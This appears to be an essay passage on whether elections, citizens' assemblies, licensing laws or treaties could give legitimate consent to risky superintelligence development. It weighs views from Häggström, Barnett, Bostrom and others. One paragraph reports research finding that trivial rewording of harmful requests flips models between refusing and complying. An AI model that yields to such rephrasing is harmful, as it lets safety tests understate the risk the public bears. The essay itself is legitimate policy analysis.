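The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. Roughly 155 million Americans, just under 2 per cent of humanity, voted in the 2024 presidential election. A bare majority of those voters would be about 1 per cent of humanity. If that majority voted to accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction, it would be accepting the risk for 8 billion people, nearly all of whom had no vote.

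A world referendum would solve only part of this problem. It would leave out about 2.4 billion people under eighteen, who have the most years to lose and whose parents might gain from a gamble that is bad for their children. Later generations could not vote either, as with nuclear waste, and an AI catastrophe might prevent them from ever existing.

### From individual to democratic consent

Häggström thinks AI developers need "democratically legitimate collective consent", but not the informed consent of every individual. He accepts Hansson's point that giving everyone a veto would block any project affecting many people, and adds that it would have halted the technological progress that made us rich.

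His argument doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. Even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects AI to wreak havoc in every part of the labour market and radically change all of society. He thinks doing this to people without clear democratic consent is unjust. He says that putting this right would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that we had neither.

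In his reply to Greenblatt, Barnett objected that consent makes sense for individuals in specific circumstances but is much less coherent for a whole society. He asked whether society had consented to agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. He would rather weigh harms and benefits, and he thinks the benefits of faster progress for people alive now outweigh the risk that AI will violently disempower them.

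Barnett is right that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution. But no one could have held such a vote, because the revolution resulted from countless decisions over more than a century. Today a few companies decide whether to train the most capable AI models, and a government could stop them. The lack of collective consent to the Industrial Revolution therefore doesn't show that collective consent to frontier AI would be meaningless.

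A more serious difficulty for Häggström is that, as with pig organs, one country's voters cannot consent on behalf of another country's voters. So it matters which institution consents and what it has the authority to permit.

### What elections and assemblies could authorise

A general election is a poor way to measure public consent to AI, because voters also have to think about taxes, wars and whether they trust the candidates. A referendum can put a single technology to the vote. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening a nuclear power station that was already complete at Zwentendorf, and it never produced electricity. Most of the people the plant would have put at risk had refused it, but their vote could not stop Czechoslovakia from building reactors at Temelín, some fifty kilometres from the Austrian border. An American referendum against superintelligence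 would likewise leave Americans exposed to whatever other countries built.

People who lose a vote can usually try to reverse the result later, which is part of why they have reason to accept it. If a referendum approved superintelligence and this proved a fatal mistake, its opponents would have no such chance. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority, but, as with cooling the planet, a very high threshold would let a few people impose the dangers of doing without the technology on everyone else.

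A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people spend months studying a question, would produce better-informed answers. Greenblatt asked Barnett to imagine a panel of 100 English speakers who talked to experts for several months and then decided how much risk of disempowerment to accept in exchange for faster AI. Barnett expected them to keep development at roughly its current pace, perhaps slightly slower and with more regulation. He doubted that their verdict would change his mind, even if they favoured a pause, because he thought a few months was too short for most people to master the subject. He pointed out that we let people with PhDs design vaccine policy.

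Experts should estimate what a vaccine does, but Kent's complaint about the collider applies if they also decide how much danger is acceptable. Barnett's other objection is better. He suspects that a panel would debate the abstract merits of a policy instead of saying what its members want for their own lives. If the question is whether people consent for themselves, the organisers would also have to ask them that.

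However well it worked, the panel could not consent for anyone else. Even as a sample it would be rough. If 60 of its 100 members said yes, the share of similarly informed people who agreed could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. Ireland made good use of such a body by having it consider a question carefully before a referendum gave the decision its authority. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. The government then held a referendum in 2018, in which 66 per cent of voters approved the change.

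The organisers would also have to let people say no. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. This gave them some influence over how the chatbot behaved, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build more powerful systems.

### Licences and treaties

A licensing law could tie democratic permission to individual AI models. Legislators would set the level of acceptable risk, and a regulator would refuse to license any model whose risk exceeded it. On Steel's view of research, the regulator's approval would count as the community's permission.

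However, people would have to be able to read the law. The American order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the country had one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The episode shows that a government can stop a company. But voters can't approve a level of risk through officials who haven't told them what it is.

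The regulator would also need tests that could detect a dangerous model. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time. A model could therefore refuse a harmful request in a test but comply when a user changed the layout of the request. Unless regulators solve this problem, the public could face a greater risk than it agreed to.

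A national licence also has no authority over foreigners, and treaties can only partly make up for this. International law binds only the states that have agreed to it (Pozen and Levinson 2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Levy and Perl describe the Council of Europe's convention on AI as the first binding international treaty on the subject, but the convention does not specify how much risk is acceptable either.

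Treaties are better suited to limiting a risk than to authorising one. The United States and China would not need Peru's permission to agree not to build superintelligence for five years, because that agreement would not endanger Peruvians. If they agreed to build it together, they would still endanger people in nearly two hundred other countries. A treaty joined by every state would come closer to permission from the world, but many of the governments would not be democratic, as with the World Health Assembly's resolution on pig organs.

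Bostrom warns that a tightly enforced global ban could become permanent or lead to a totalitarian system of control, while a loosely enforced one could leave development to the least cooperative countries. He thinks a more limited agreement might avoid some of these dangers. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Such a pause would also give other governments time to consult their citizens.

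### Can a majority vote to risk other people's lives?

If 51 per cent of a country's people voted to kill the other 49 per cent and divide up their property, doing so would still be impermissible, however democratic the procedure. An opponent of superintelligence might argue that if a majority can't authorise killing a minority, it can't authorise a 10 per cent chance of killing them either.

The obvious reply is that people who vote for superintelligence would share both the danger and the benefits with those who vote against it, whereas a majority that votes to murder a minority exempts itself. Democracies often impose shared risks. When a parliament raises the speed limit, more people die on the roads, including some who opposed the change, but few people think the parliament has authorised murder.

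The reply rebuts the claim that a majority may never put a minority's lives at risk, but it is less convincing for a risk this large. A 10 per cent chance of death is four thousand times the annual risk of dying on British roads. The danger is also shared less evenly than it seems. If superintelligence gave everyone 20 more years, older voters could approve a risk that was good for them and bad for the young, much as a village might accept nuclear waste when most of the danger falls on others.

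Conscription is a closer comparison. Democracies have voted to send unwilling young men to war, and about 2.5 per cent of the Americans who served in the Second World War died. Many people think this was justified, mainly because defeat would have been terrible and volunteers alone might not have prevented it. The same vote would not have justified conscripting men for a war of conquest.

A democratic vote can be a fair way to decide whether a grave risk is necessary, but it does not make an unnecessary risk permissible. People who voted against superintelligence would have a weaker complaint if it were the only way to find cures that would save tens of millions of lives a year, and if its supporters had first done everything they could to make it safe. Their complaint would be much stronger if specialised AI could have found most of those cures without endangering everyone.
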